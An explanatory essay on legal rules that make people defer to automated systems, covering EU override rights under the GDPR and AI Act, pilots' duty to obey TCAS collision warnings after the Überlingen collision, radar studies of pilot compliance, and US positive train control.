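# When should law require people to defer to automated systems?

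## What it means for law to put a machine in charge

Law usually treats a machine as a tool and leaves the decision to the person using it. In a few settings, mostly in transport, regulators have made the machine's output or action prevail when it conflicts with the person's decision. Rules with this effect are rules of legal deference. Pilots and train drivers worked under such rules long before current AI systems existed.

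Aircraft collision avoidance is the clearest example. Suppose two airliners are converging and an air traffic controller tells one crew to descend. At almost the same moment, that aircraft's collision avoidance computer, which has been exchanging signals with the other aircraft's computer, issues an instruction to climb, called a resolution advisory (RA). The crew cannot do both and has no time to investigate. If the other crew has an RA to descend, obeying the controller would make both aircraft descend. Crews therefore need to know in advance which instruction to follow, and international aviation rules require them to follow the RA rather than the controller.

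That rule governs only one kind of conflict, for well under a minute, and the controller directs the flight before and after. Other legal rules that require deference work quite differently, which matters for anyone who wants to copy them elsewhere.

### Five ways of shifting authority

Law can move authority from a person to a machine in at least five ways, which differ in whom the law addresses and how much choice the person keeps.

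1. The law can require a manufacturer or operator to install a machine that intervenes by itself. A train protection system brakes the train when the driver has failed to.
2. It can impose a duty to obey on the user, as when a pilot must fly the climb that an RA calls for.
3. It can restrict manual control, so that an operation may take place only, or normally, under automatic control. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, gives the example of airliners that may fly with only a thousand feet of height between them if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying.
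4. It can make the output bind an official. A statute would do this if it obliged a benefits officer to pay whatever sum a program had calculated.
5. Negligence law can penalise a person for ignoring the machine. A court would be applying such a rule if it awarded damages against a doctor for dismissing a diagnostic program's correct warning.

A train driver has no decision left to make once the brakes have come on. The doctor in the last example keeps full control over the treatment, and is liable only if the patient comes to harm and a court finds that dismissing the machine's output was unreasonable. Both cases give that output a legal weight that the person cannot cancel just by disagreeing, though it is a stretch to say that both put the machine in charge.

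Lobel, a law professor who argues for legal duties to automate, writes that virtually no frameworks mandate automation, even where evidence shows it to be the safest course. That fairly describes the law on recent AI systems, but it is too strong for machines in general, as the autopilot example in the same essay suggests.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) surveys the same subject more broadly. It found that existing law variously requires, encourages, discourages or prohibits human involvement in automated decisions, often by accident. For example, makers of software that supports doctors' decisions can avoid a costly regulatory process by keeping a doctor involved, without anyone checking whether the doctor's involvement improves the decision. The five forms above mostly discourage or prohibit human involvement, but the duty to obey fits awkwardly because it keeps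 the pilot at the controls while removing the pilot's discretion.

### Presence, priority and override

Arguments about mandatory automation often treat three separate questions as one: whether the machine must be present, whether its output must prevail when it conflicts with human judgment, and whether a person may still override it.

A regulator could require a hospital to run every scan through a diagnostic program but leave the radiologist free to disagree with the result. Using the machine would then be compulsory, but the machine would have no authority. A machine can also have authority when its use is optional. No airline has to use the flight levels where aircraft pass a thousand feet apart, but one that does must accept the restriction on manual flying there.

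To override a machine is to reject, stop or reverse its decision. A person may have the physical means to do this without legal permission, or the reverse. In aviation, a collision-avoidance system's resolution advisory (RA) must prevail over the controller's instruction, but the pilot still has the controls and may depart from the RA if following it would endanger the aircraft. The machine therefore has priority over the controller and a qualified priority over the pilot. When a vehicle brakes automatically because the driver has not acted in time, its designers may decide in hardware whether the driver can override it, by including or leaving out a way to cancel the braking. A statute that says only that a vehicle "must have automatic braking" requires the system to be installed, but may not settle whether the driver can cancel the braking or is allowed to.

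### The opposite default in European law

Outside these settings, the law tends to presume the opposite. Two provisions of European Union law express this presumption most clearly, one by protecting the person about whom a machine decides and the other by equipping a person to supervise the machine.

The first is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is a lender's automatic refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result, while a law that authorises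 such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

Article 22 has two main limits. It covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it does not apply when a person takes a real part in the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this limit in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, by treating a credit score as itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Article 22 also makes an exception for decisions authorised by law. This exception matters more for legal deference, because it allows a parliament to legislate for a program to decide certain claims alone.

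The text of Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even where a person could have taken it, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital rights network that welcomed the omission. The Council announced an agreed position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the following day that the EU institutions would negotiate next. The existing wording therefore remained the law.

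The second provision is Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adopted in 2024. It covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including systems used in recruitment, credit, education, asylum and the administration of justice. The provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must build it so that people can oversee it effectively. The deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must assign competent people to oversee it.

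Article 14(4), whose official text appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what those people must be able to do. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system or to "disregard, override or reverse the output", and to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar so that it halts in a safe state. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for argument about how much oversight a given system needs.

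Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reads the article as requiring a person who can in fact override the system, not one who merely sits beside it. That reading fits the text. It also means that a statute forbidding officials to depart from the output of a high-risk system would be hard to reconcile with the Act, which guarantees their power to disregard that output "in any particular situation". The same statute might be allowed under Article 22 of the GDPR if it contained suitable safeguards.

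Such laws are often said to require a "human in the loop". Strictly, the phrase means that a person must take part in, or approve, each decision. Crootof and colleagues define it more loosely, as an individual involved in a particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm, and they deliberately do not require that the individual be effective. By their definition, an official who approves every output unread is in the loop. So is the pilot who obeys an RA, so the law can require a person to defer to a machine while keeping that person in the loop.

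Article 14 mostly requires less than the strict arrangement, since an overseer who can stop the system need not approve each output. It requires more for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer of such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

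Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on a machine by accepting its output without checking it enough. Psychologists documented it in aviation decades ago. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one the Act mentions. They also observe that the provider's duty is to make awareness of the bias possible. Article 14 does not require anyone to show that overseers actually resist it.

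In a medical experiment that Bauer cites, 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans with and without AI help. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with the help. That figure does not show whether they made more or fewer errors with the help than without it. A person can be biased towards a machine and still do better with it, which is one reason why automation bias does not by itself determine who should make the final decision.

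Article 14 does not yet apply to anyone. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates depend on the kind of system:

| High-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses such as recruitment, credit and asylum (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
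| Regulated products and their safety components, such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, changed or not |

Europe's general guarantee of a power to override, Article 14 of the Act, also has a gap: for now, it does not cover the industries in which law has most often required people to defer. The Act splits its list of regulated products in two, and under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, only a handful of its articles apply to the second group, Section B. Article 14 is not among them. Section B, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*, includes civil aviation security, two- and three-wheeled vehicles, cars, railways and aircraft. Under the amending law, the separate rules for these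 products are expected to adopt equivalent requirements in due course, and for aviation the Commission must take them "into account".

### Four things to ask of every rule

Whether a particular rule of deference is justified depends on the answers to four questions, about evidence, override, liability and fallback.

The evidence threshold is the proof of comparative performance that the law demanded before it moved authority to the machine. The machine must be compared with the people who would otherwise decide, under the conditions in which they would decide, since a machine with many faults can still outperform a tired driver. A rule of deference affects the decision only when the machine and the person disagree, so the most important figure is how often the machine is right in those cases. An overall accuracy score may not show this.

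The override question is when a person may reject the machine's output, and how well people judge when to do so. Suppose a machine issues 100 instructions and 90 are correct. Strict obedience produces ten errors. Suppose instead that a person may override the machine, and catches six of the ten wrong instructions but also rejects nine of the 90 correct ones. Four of the original errors remain, and the person adds nine false overrides, meaning rejections of correct instructions, for a total of thirteen errors. With three false overrides instead of nine, the total would be seven, and the power to override would be worth having. This arithmetic treats all errors as equally serious, which they seldom are, since one collision may do more harm than many needless climbs.

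Liability concerns who pays when a person follows a machine that is wrong because the law requires it, or fails to follow one that is right. It also changes behaviour. For example, Crootof and colleagues warn that makers of self-driving cars may have reason to hand control to the driver in a split-second emergency, because the driver is then more likely to be blamed for the crash.

A fallback is what takes over when the automated system fails or is switched off. It may be a second machine, a safe stop or a person, but a person can serve as a fallback only with enough time and practice to take over. In sixteen crashes that the US road safety regulator examined, as Crootof and colleagues recount, Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system gave up control less than one second before the first impact, when the human driver could do almost nothing.

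## Aircraft collision warnings that pilots must obey

The duty of pilots to follow collision warnings is the best-documented duty to obey a machine. Investigators have reconstructed two encounters in which one crew obeyed and the other did not, and radar recordings show how pilots generally respond. The United States required collision-warning equipment in larger airliners by the end of 1993, and in 1995 it wrote into its regulations that pilots could depart from a controller's clearance to follow a warning. International rules began to turn that permission into a duty only after a collision in 2002.

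The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for civil flying, calls the equipment ACAS II (airborne collision avoidance system). Airlines carry a product called TCAS II (traffic alert and collision avoidance system), and the industry uses the two names more or less interchangeably.

### How TCAS II chooses a manoeuvre

TCAS II works independently of air traffic control. The figures below come from ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter to governments that includes a training syllabus on what pilots must know about the system. Later versions of the software have changed some details.

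1. TCAS interrogates the transponders of other aircraft within about 14 nautical miles. The replies give their distance and, if the transponder reports it, their altitude. An aircraft without a transponder is invisible to the system.
2. The computer estimates the time left until the two aircraft are closest, which is roughly the distance between them divided by their closing speed. Two airliners ten nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 40 seconds.
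3. Between 48 and 15 seconds before the closest point, depending on altitude, it issues a traffic advisory. The pilots look for the other aircraft but do not manoeuvre yet.
4. If the projected vertical gap is still too small, it issues an RA 35 to 15 seconds before the closest point. It chooses a climb, a descent or a limit on vertical speed that should produce a gap of 300 feet at low altitude and up to 700 feet at high altitude. It never calls for a turn, because it cannot measure the other aircraft's bearing accurately enough.
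5. If the other aircraft also has ACAS II, the two computers exchange messages so that their RAs are complementary. Once one has chosen to climb, the other may only choose to descend.
6. The computer reassesses the encounter every second. It may strengthen, weaken or reverse the RA until it announces that the aircraft is clear of the conflict.

The pilot should start responding to a first resolution advisory (RA) within five seconds, with an acceleration of about a quarter of g, and to a changed RA within two and a half seconds. The standard rate of climb or descent is 1,500 feet per minute. The system calculates the RA on the assumption that the pilot will respond this way, so a slow or weak response undermines the calculation even if the pilot moves in the right direction.

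TCAS has no data on what the controller has cleared either aircraft to do. If one airliner is climbing fast and will level off a thousand feet below another, the computer may project that the climb will continue. The US Federal Aviation Administration rule *Notification to Air Traffic Control (ATC) of Deviations From ATC Clearances* (1995) mentions 16 encounters in two years in which TCAS directed pilots through each other's altitudes although controllers had separated them safely. New software fixed that fault, but RAs to level off remain common because TCAS still can't take clearances into account. An RA may therefore be unnecessary, and the pilot usually can't find out in time.

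Warnings about the ground or windshear take precedence over TCAS, and TCAS stops issuing resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet.

### Two encounters with contradictory instructions

On 31 January 2001 a Japan Airlines Boeing 747, flight 907, was climbing away from Tokyo with 427 people aboard. A DC-10 of the same airline, flight 958, was cruising nearby at 37,000 feet with 250 aboard. Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission found that a trainee controller had mixed up the two flights and told the 747 to descend. TCAS instructed the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The DC-10's captain obeyed TCAS and the 747's captain obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

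The 747's captain feared that the aircraft had too little thrust to climb and might stall, according to Tokyo Weekender's *On this Day in Japan*. He had good reason to disobey if he was right, but otherwise this was a false override, made in seconds, on a matter that a captain might be expected to judge better than TCAS could. Meanwhile, a supervisor who tried to intervene called flight 957, which did not exist. The 747 dived under the DC-10, passing it at a distance of 105 to 165 metres horizontally and 20 to 60 metres vertically, according to Aviation Safety Network. The manoeuvre injured 100 people, nine seriously.

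Seventeen months later, the same conflict of instructions ended in a collision. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft approached each other at right angles over Überlingen in southern Germany, both at 36,000 feet. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, and noticed late that the two aircraft were converging. The sequence below combines *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's federal accident investigators (BFU), with *T154 / B752, en-route, Uberlingen Germany, 2002*, from the online aviation safety library SKYbrary.

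| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:54 | The Tupolev starts to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Boeing's crew obeys |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not hear |
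| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people aboard died, and lawsuits and prosecutions followed. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend when the RA came. The controller then repeated the instruction to descend, this time telling them to do so quickly. They acknowledged the controller but never mentioned their RA. Neither pilot had experience responding to a real RA, and their training simulator had no TCAS.

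The aircraft collided about 1,100 feet below their cruising altitude, after the Boeing's crew followed their RA to descend and the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller instead of theirs. If the Boeing's crew had ignored their RA and stayed level, the Tupolev would probably have passed well beneath them. TCAS would have separated the aircraft as designed if both crews had followed their RAs.

FlightGlobal reported in the months after the collision that Russian procedure gave priority to the controller's instructions, while procedures from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities gave priority to the RA. It concluded that both crews had followed their own countries' procedures. That conclusion slightly overstates how clear the Tupolev's operations manual was. According to SKYbrary, the manual prohibited manoeuvres contrary to an RA but also stated that "ATC measures are the main and major condition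 of collision avoidance", so even a crew that had read it closely would not have known which instruction to follow. The BFU listed contradictory and incomplete rules among the systemic causes of the accident, along with the staffing practices in Zurich.

### From permission to duty

Before 1995, US regulations allowed a pilot to depart from a clearance only in an emergency. The FAA had promised not to punish pilots who deviated because of an RA, but the text still implied that a crew should first decide whether it had an emergency. Airlines asked for a change so that crews would not hesitate over this. The FAA declined to call an RA an emergency and instead made it a separate ground for deviating, so crews no longer had to rely on their general emergency authority. The amendment also required the pilot to tell the controller about the deviation as soon as possible.

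The rule permitted pilots to obey an RA, but its preamble said they "should" manoeuvre as the RA indicates unless doing so would jeopardise the flight or the crew has definitely seen the aircraft that caused the RA. The US controllers' union objected that the air traffic system had become less safe since TCAS was introduced. The FAA replied that years of surveys and incident data had already led to better training and software, and that the union had given no specific examples of how the rule would reduce safety.

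ICAO had already told pilots to follow the RA when it conflicted with a controller's instruction, in a training syllabus first sent to governments in 1997. But that sentence was deep in an attachment, and another in ICAO's operating procedures weakened it. According to FlightGlobal, it said that nothing in the procedures should prevent pilots from "exercising their best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. The Japanese investigators asked for rules that gave the RA priority over the controller, according to Fullbrook (2002). They published their report on 12 July 2002, eleven days after Überlingen.

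ICAO's letter followed on 30 August. It asked governments to make sure that national rules and airline manuals stressed the importance of following an RA and never manoeuvring against it, even if a controller gave contrary instructions. Its syllabus also required airlines to specify in advance when a crew need not follow an RA, rather than leave this to the crew's discretion.

In March 2003, ICAO's Council adopted a standard requiring every airline's operations manual to cover collision avoidance, including policy, procedures and training, from 27 November, according to ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003). The Council also approved stronger operating procedures for pilots. German investigators wanted stricter wording. In October 2002, they had recommended that pilots be required to follow an RA whether a contrary instruction came before, during or after it. In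 May 2004, in a recommendation that SKYbrary reproduces, they proposed a binding duty to act on an RA immediately and fly as it indicates, "unless doing so would jeopardise the safety of the airplane". Pilots should also "never manoeuvre in the opposite sense to an RA".

ICAO's present procedures and the European Union's rules of the air impose the duty in almost the same words, and both add that it holds even when the RA conflicts with a controller's instruction. They keep the exception for danger to the aircraft but omit the FAA's second exception, for a crew that can see the other aircraft. A pilot who declines an RA on safety grounds may stay on the present path but may not manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the RA. This distinction is sensible because flying against an RA is much worse than failing to act on it.

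Once a pilot reports an RA, the controller must also not try to change that aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports returning to the clearance. This protects crews that report an RA, but it would not have helped at Überlingen, where the Tupolev's crew did not report theirs and the controller missed the Boeing's report.

Guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, lists what pilots must do during and after an RA, such as notifying the controller and returning to the assigned level. But it ends by requiring them to follow company procedures, "which may differ from the above". Letting procedures vary between companies is odd for a rule meant to ensure uniformity.

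### Whether coordination justifies a binding rule

The usual argument for requiring pilots to obey is that one crew's discretion endangers people on another aircraft. In a coordinated encounter, the Boeing's computer signals to the Tupolev's that it will direct the Boeing to descend. If the Tupolev's crew then disregards its RA, the Boeing is less protected too. According to ICAO's syllabus, a crew that ignores an RA leaves the other aircraft's system less effective than if the disobedient aircraft had carried no ACAS at all. This is because the other system has ruled out half its options to coordinate with a manoeuvre that the crew does not make.

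Pilots' skill is therefore a weak argument for giving them discretion. Even a pilot who judges distances very well cannot know what the other crew has decided. Telling both pilots to use their best judgement leaves each to guess what the other will do, with perhaps half a minute to act.

But the need for coordination alone would justify any rule that everyone follows, including "always obey the controller." The main reason to favor TCAS, given by ICAO, is that the controller may not know that an RA exists and may unwittingly contradict it. A controller also has to notice the conflict, name the right aircraft and get through on the radio, and at least one of these steps went wrong in each of the two encounters. TCAS also recalculates every second, whereas investigators recommended after Überlingen that the radar in Zurich refresh its display at least every eight seconds.

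Some of these reasons could weaken. In 2003, ICAO proposed studying whether aircraft could transmit their resolution advisories (RAs) automatically to the controller's screen. A controller who could see an RA would be less likely to contradict it, but would still be too slow to arrange a safe pair of manoeuvres in the seconds left.

The coordination argument also applies to relatively few encounters. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), the largest European radar study of RAs, found that both aircraft received an RA in only 172 of 1,084 encounters, or 16 per cent. In the other 912, there was no second RA to coordinate with. The duty to obey in those cases must be justified by the machine's speed, the controller's ignorance of the RA and the limited harm in obeying an unnecessary one. An unnecessary RA normally causes a brief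 change of altitude, though it may take the aircraft towards a third aircraft that TCAS does not yet treat as a threat. The study found no encounter with multiple threats in a year of data.

A rule limited to coordinated encounters would fit the argument more closely, but it would be useless in practice because a pilot cannot be expected to work out within five seconds whether the other crew also has an RA. It is reasonable to make the duty broader than the argument requires so that pilots can remember it under stress.

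Neither the FAA's rule nor ICAO's letter measures the evidence threshold directly by giving a figure for how often TCAS is right when it disagrees with a pilot or a controller. ICAO cited monitoring programmes that had recorded many events in which the system helped, and the FAA mentioned a captain who credited it with saving nearly 700 people in two 747s. This evidence shows that the system can prevent collisions, but it is weaker evidence on whether a binding duty works better than strong advice that leaves room for judgement. On that question, the regulators relied mainly on the reasoning about coordination.

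### How often pilots comply

A duty to obey collision warnings improves safety only if pilots obey, and EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, has long doubted that they do. It warned in *Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (November 2002) that inappropriate responses to resolution advisories (RAs) seriously degrade the system's safety benefits. Michalski and Drozdowski, who work at EUROCONTROL, later measured the problem using 12 months of radar data from the busy core of European airspace.

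The data covered more than nine million flight hours and more than a million times when two aircraft came near each other. The study selected 1,176 first RAs from this data that lasted at least eight seconds, since a shorter one may not give the pilot time to respond. It could not score 144 of them because the radar messages omitted the vertical speed the pilot was supposed to avoid.

Michalski and Drozdowski scored the rest in two ways. Method A compared the aircraft's vertical speed at a fixed moment with the speed the RA required. They added Method B after critics pointed out that no pilot can reverse a climb instantly. It allows five seconds to react, assumes an acceleration of a quarter of g, and tolerates an error of 300 feet per minute, so it gives credit for a manoeuvre that is on course to reach the required speed. The overall figures cover 1,032 RAs for Method A and 894 for Method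 B.

| Response eight seconds after the RA | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Right direction, too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | No such category | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The very large gap in the "opposite" row comes mostly from how the two methods define an opposite response. If an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute, about the average in one group of level-off RAs, it will still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute after five seconds of reaction time and three of proper deceleration. Method A can count that as flying against the RA, although the pilot has done everything expected. According to the study, Method A probably overcounts opposite responses, and Method B looks like the fairer guide to what pilots were trying to do. The 34 per cent is therefore not the share of pilots who defied TCAS.

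Many pilots still did not comply fully under Method B. When RAs told them to climb or descend, which requires the most decisive change of course, at most about a third responded fully, and nearly a quarter showed no measurable response after eight seconds. Airline crews followed RAs fully more often than business aircraft crews did, at 59 per cent against 40 per cent.

Poor responses seem to leave aircraft closer together. Among close encounters with a climb RA, the aircraft passed on average 625 feet apart vertically when the pilot followed it (two cases) and 297 feet apart when the pilot did not respond (17 cases). Descend RAs showed a similar pattern. Level-off RAs showed no clear effect, partly because the closest approach may come long after the RA. Michalski and Drozdowski do not estimate how many collisions better compliance would prevent, and such small samples would hardly support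 an estimate.

Pilots describe their own conduct more favourably. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* summarises a survey, run jointly with IATA, in which 3,800 pilots reported not following 15 per cent of RAs and responding in the opposite direction to 6 per cent. SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey* notes that participation was voluntary, that the questions covered five years up to 2017, and that earlier estimates of non-compliance had ranged from 1 to 35 per cent.

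The survey and the radar study may agree more closely than they appear to. When Method B's weak responses are counted with its full ones, 86 per cent of pilots were at least moving the right way, close to the 85 per cent implied by the survey. A pilot who eased into a climb too slowly would probably remember having followed the RA. Most likely, outright refusal is uncommon but inadequate response is very common. The two sources still differ on opposite responses, and neither is enough to resolve the difference.

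Low compliance is especially damaging in coordinated encounters, where the scheme relies on both crews following their RAs. If each crew followed its RA fully 55 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both would do so in only about 30 per cent of these encounters. At 85 per cent compliance, both would do so in about 72 per cent. Many partial responses are good enough to avoid a collision, so the remaining encounters would not all be failures.

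The reasons for disobedience are harder to establish, because radar does not record them. In the survey, sight of the other aircraft accounted for 45 per cent of the RAs not followed. But the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, responded to the radar findings by warning that the aircraft a crew can see may not be the one on the TCAS display, FlightGlobal reported. The radar study also found many poor responses at high altitude, contrary to the common belief that pilots ignore RAs mainly at low altitude, where they can see other traffic more easily.

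Some aircraft fly without this protection. In a 14-day sample of airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found that 0.6 per cent spent at least five minutes above 10,000 feet with TCAS set to give traffic advisories only, and a further 1.4 per cent reported it out of service. The rules in most of Europe let an aircraft fly with a broken TCAS for up to ten days, or up to three in German airspace. The aircraft then relies on controllers and on its pilots watching for other aircraft. This is tolerable because TCAS is a last resort that most flights never need.

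### Letting the autopilot fly the RA

If many pilots respond late or weakly, an aircraft maker can automate the response. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* presents two functions as remedies for poor compliance, one of which links TCAS to the autopilot. The autopilot then flies the required climb or descent, though the pilot can still disconnect it and take over. When a pilot is flying by hand, the same function shows on the cockpit display how to pitch the aircraft.

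In the terms used earlier, this changes a duty to obey into automatic intervention with an override. A pilot who hesitates or does nothing now follows the RA, and has to act to depart from it. The function should remove most weak and late responses, but the radar study cannot confirm this because it did not separate aircraft that had the function from those that did not.

Airbus's other function is designed to prevent needless RAs. It reduces an aircraft's vertical speed as it nears its assigned altitude with other traffic close by, so that TCAS is less likely to project a collision. Focusing on this situation makes sense because 65 per cent of the first RAs in the European study were instructions to level off. Fewer needless alerts should also give pilots less reason to doubt the next one, though the study did not test this.

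ACAS X, the designated successor to TCAS II, chooses RAs differently. Engineers wrote and adjusted the rules of TCAS by hand. For ACAS X, the developers built a probabilistic model of how two aircraft may move over the next seconds and assigned a penalty to each bad outcome, very high for a collision and small for alerting or reversing an RA. A computer then works backwards from the closest point of approach. For each combination of altitudes, vertical speeds and time remaining, it finds the advice with the lowest expected total penalty and stores it in a table. In flight, the equipment looks up the current situation in the table and updates the advice as the encounter develops.

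In the developers' simulations, ACAS X produced fewer collisions than TCAS II while issuing fewer alerts. This is a stronger kind of evidence than the authorities cited when they made TCAS binding, because the simulations put both systems through the same encounters. But it does not show how either system would compare with a pilot free to disagree. The results also depend on how the simulated pilots behave. A common assumption is ICAO's standard pilot, who reacts in five seconds and pulls a quarter of g every time, whereas studies of real encounters have found that responses vary with altitude, vertical speed and the type of RA. If real crews keep responding to climb and descend RAs as they did in the European data, the benefit of ACAS X will be smaller than in those simulations unless the autopilot flies its instructions.

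## Automatic braking in trains and cars

Positive train control (PTC) brakes a train when its driver has not, so it does not depend on the driver's obedience. A pilot who ignores an RA can go on flying as before, but a US train driver who ignores a PTC warning soon loses control of the brakes. Drivers have almost no way to override PTC, so it avoids the compliance problem that radar studies found among pilots. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) in cars also acts when the driver has not, but it leaves the driver more control, and regulators justified it with a different kind of evidence.

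### How PTC stops a train

US law requires positive train control (PTC), a system that has to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by excessive speed, incursions into work zones and movements through switches left in the wrong position. The requirement covers main lines with regular intercity or commuter passenger services, and the largest railroads' busier freight lines that carry materials poisonous to inhale. *Positive Train Control Systems* (2024), a proposal by the Federal Railroad Administration, the US railway safety regulator, puts the total at nearly 59,000 route miles.

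Signals and sensors along the track supply the train's speed limits and its movement authority, meaning how far it may go, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018). The onboard computer combines these with the train's position and speed, and works out how much distance the train needs to stop:

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes take full effect, and *a* the deceleration after that. The first term is the distance covered during the delay and the second is the distance covered while braking.

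A loaded freight train travelling at 50 mph (22.4 metres per second) needs about 1,890 metres (1.2 miles) and more than two and a half minutes to stop, assuming a 10-second delay before braking and a deceleration of 0.15 metres per second squared. That deceleration is plausible for a heavy train, though real trains vary a good deal. The train covers 224 metres during the delay and another 1,665 metres while braking. A driver who first sees an obstacle half a mile away can't stop in time.

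The computer repeats the calculation as the train moves. The results form a braking curve, which gives the highest speed from which the train can still stop in the distance left. On the same assumptions, that speed is about 35 mph with 1,000 metres to go and 24 mph with 500 metres to go. As the train's speed nears this limit, the computer warns the driver, and if the driver does not slow down enough, it applies the brakes.

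The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of deceleration. If the train in the example slowed at only 0.10 metres per second squared, it would need about 2,720 metres to stop and would overrun the stopping point by more than 800 metres. Designers therefore have to allow for poor brakes, which means PTC will sometimes stop a train whose driver could safely have braked later.

Positive train control (PTC) checks what the train is doing, so the driver can prevent an intervention by braking in time but cannot cancel one by acknowledging the warning. Once PTC has applied the brakes, the driver generally cannot release them until the train has stopped. The automatic train stop, an older device, is one of those that federal rules have required for the fastest passenger trains since 1947. It applies the brakes if the driver fails to acknowledge a signal, so a driver who acknowledges the signal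 out of habit and then forgets it can defeat the device.

The driver decides how to handle the train within the limits PTC enforces, whereas the automatic system on Washington's metro drives the train.

### When PTC fails or is switched off

Federal regulations prohibit anyone from disabling a locomotive's safety devices without authority. A person who does so wilfully faces a civil penalty and may be barred from safety-sensitive railway work. A driver who thinks positive train control (PTC) is too restrictive therefore cannot lawfully switch it off for that reason.

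Stranding a train between stations creates its own problems, so a train whose positive train control (PTC) fails during a journey may continue under restrictions, including speed limits that depend on which signal or train control system is still working. If PTC fails to start before departure, the train is generally not allowed to leave. Until the end of 2022, a temporary provision allowed trains to depart in that situation, subject to restrictions.

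The stricter rule stranded passengers and held up freight. The Federal Railroad Administration reported that in 2023, PTC failed to start on about 236 passenger trains and 894 freight trains, not counting faults in the trains' own equipment. Railroads also told the agency about eight outages that year, each affecting several trains.

In October 2024, the FRA proposed new rules for three situations:

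- After an outage that affects several trains, railroads could run them for 24 hours under the restrictions that already apply to failures during a journey. After that, trains would have to slow to "restricted speed", at which a driver can stop within half the distance visible ahead and may never exceed 20 mph.
- A railroad that wanted to switch PTC off for repairs or construction would have to justify the outage, supply a safety analysis and show that the outage was as short and limited as possible.
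- Passenger equipment with no passengers aboard could travel to a workshop without working PTC, at limited speed and with no other traffic on that stretch of track.

The FRA estimated net benefits of $81.8 million over ten years, mostly from keeping trains running during planned outages. It counted only administrative costs, so it assumed that lower speeds make up for the missing protection. This is reasonable for a short outage, because the fallback is a human driver, whose task is much easier at lower speeds. By the formula, halving the example train's speed to 25 mph cuts its stopping distance from 1,890 metres to about 530.

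### Why Congress acted against the cost estimates

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot regulate, first asked the Federal Railroad Administration to study automatic train control in 1970. A head-on collision at Darien, Connecticut, had killed four people the year before. The board put the technology on its first list of "most wanted" safety improvements in 1990 and kept it there until 2008.

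The FRA resisted mainly because of cost. According to the Congressional Research Service, it replied to the board in 1998 that passenger railroads should not bear a burden that would make them cut services and push passengers towards less safe ways of travelling. That is a serious objection to any expensive safety rule for trains, because some of the passengers who leave will drive instead.

Two accidents increased political support for requiring positive train control (PTC). In January 2005, a freight train in Graniteville, South Carolina, ran through a wrongly set switch and hit another train. Chlorine escaped from a tank car, killing nine people and forcing 5,400 to leave their homes. Bills to require PTC followed in 2007. On 12 September 2008, a commuter train and a freight train collided head-on at Chatsworth, California, killing 25 people and injuring more than 100. The commuter train's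 driver had probably missed a red signal while texting. The President signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act 34 days later, which set a deadline of 31 December 2015 for installing PTC.

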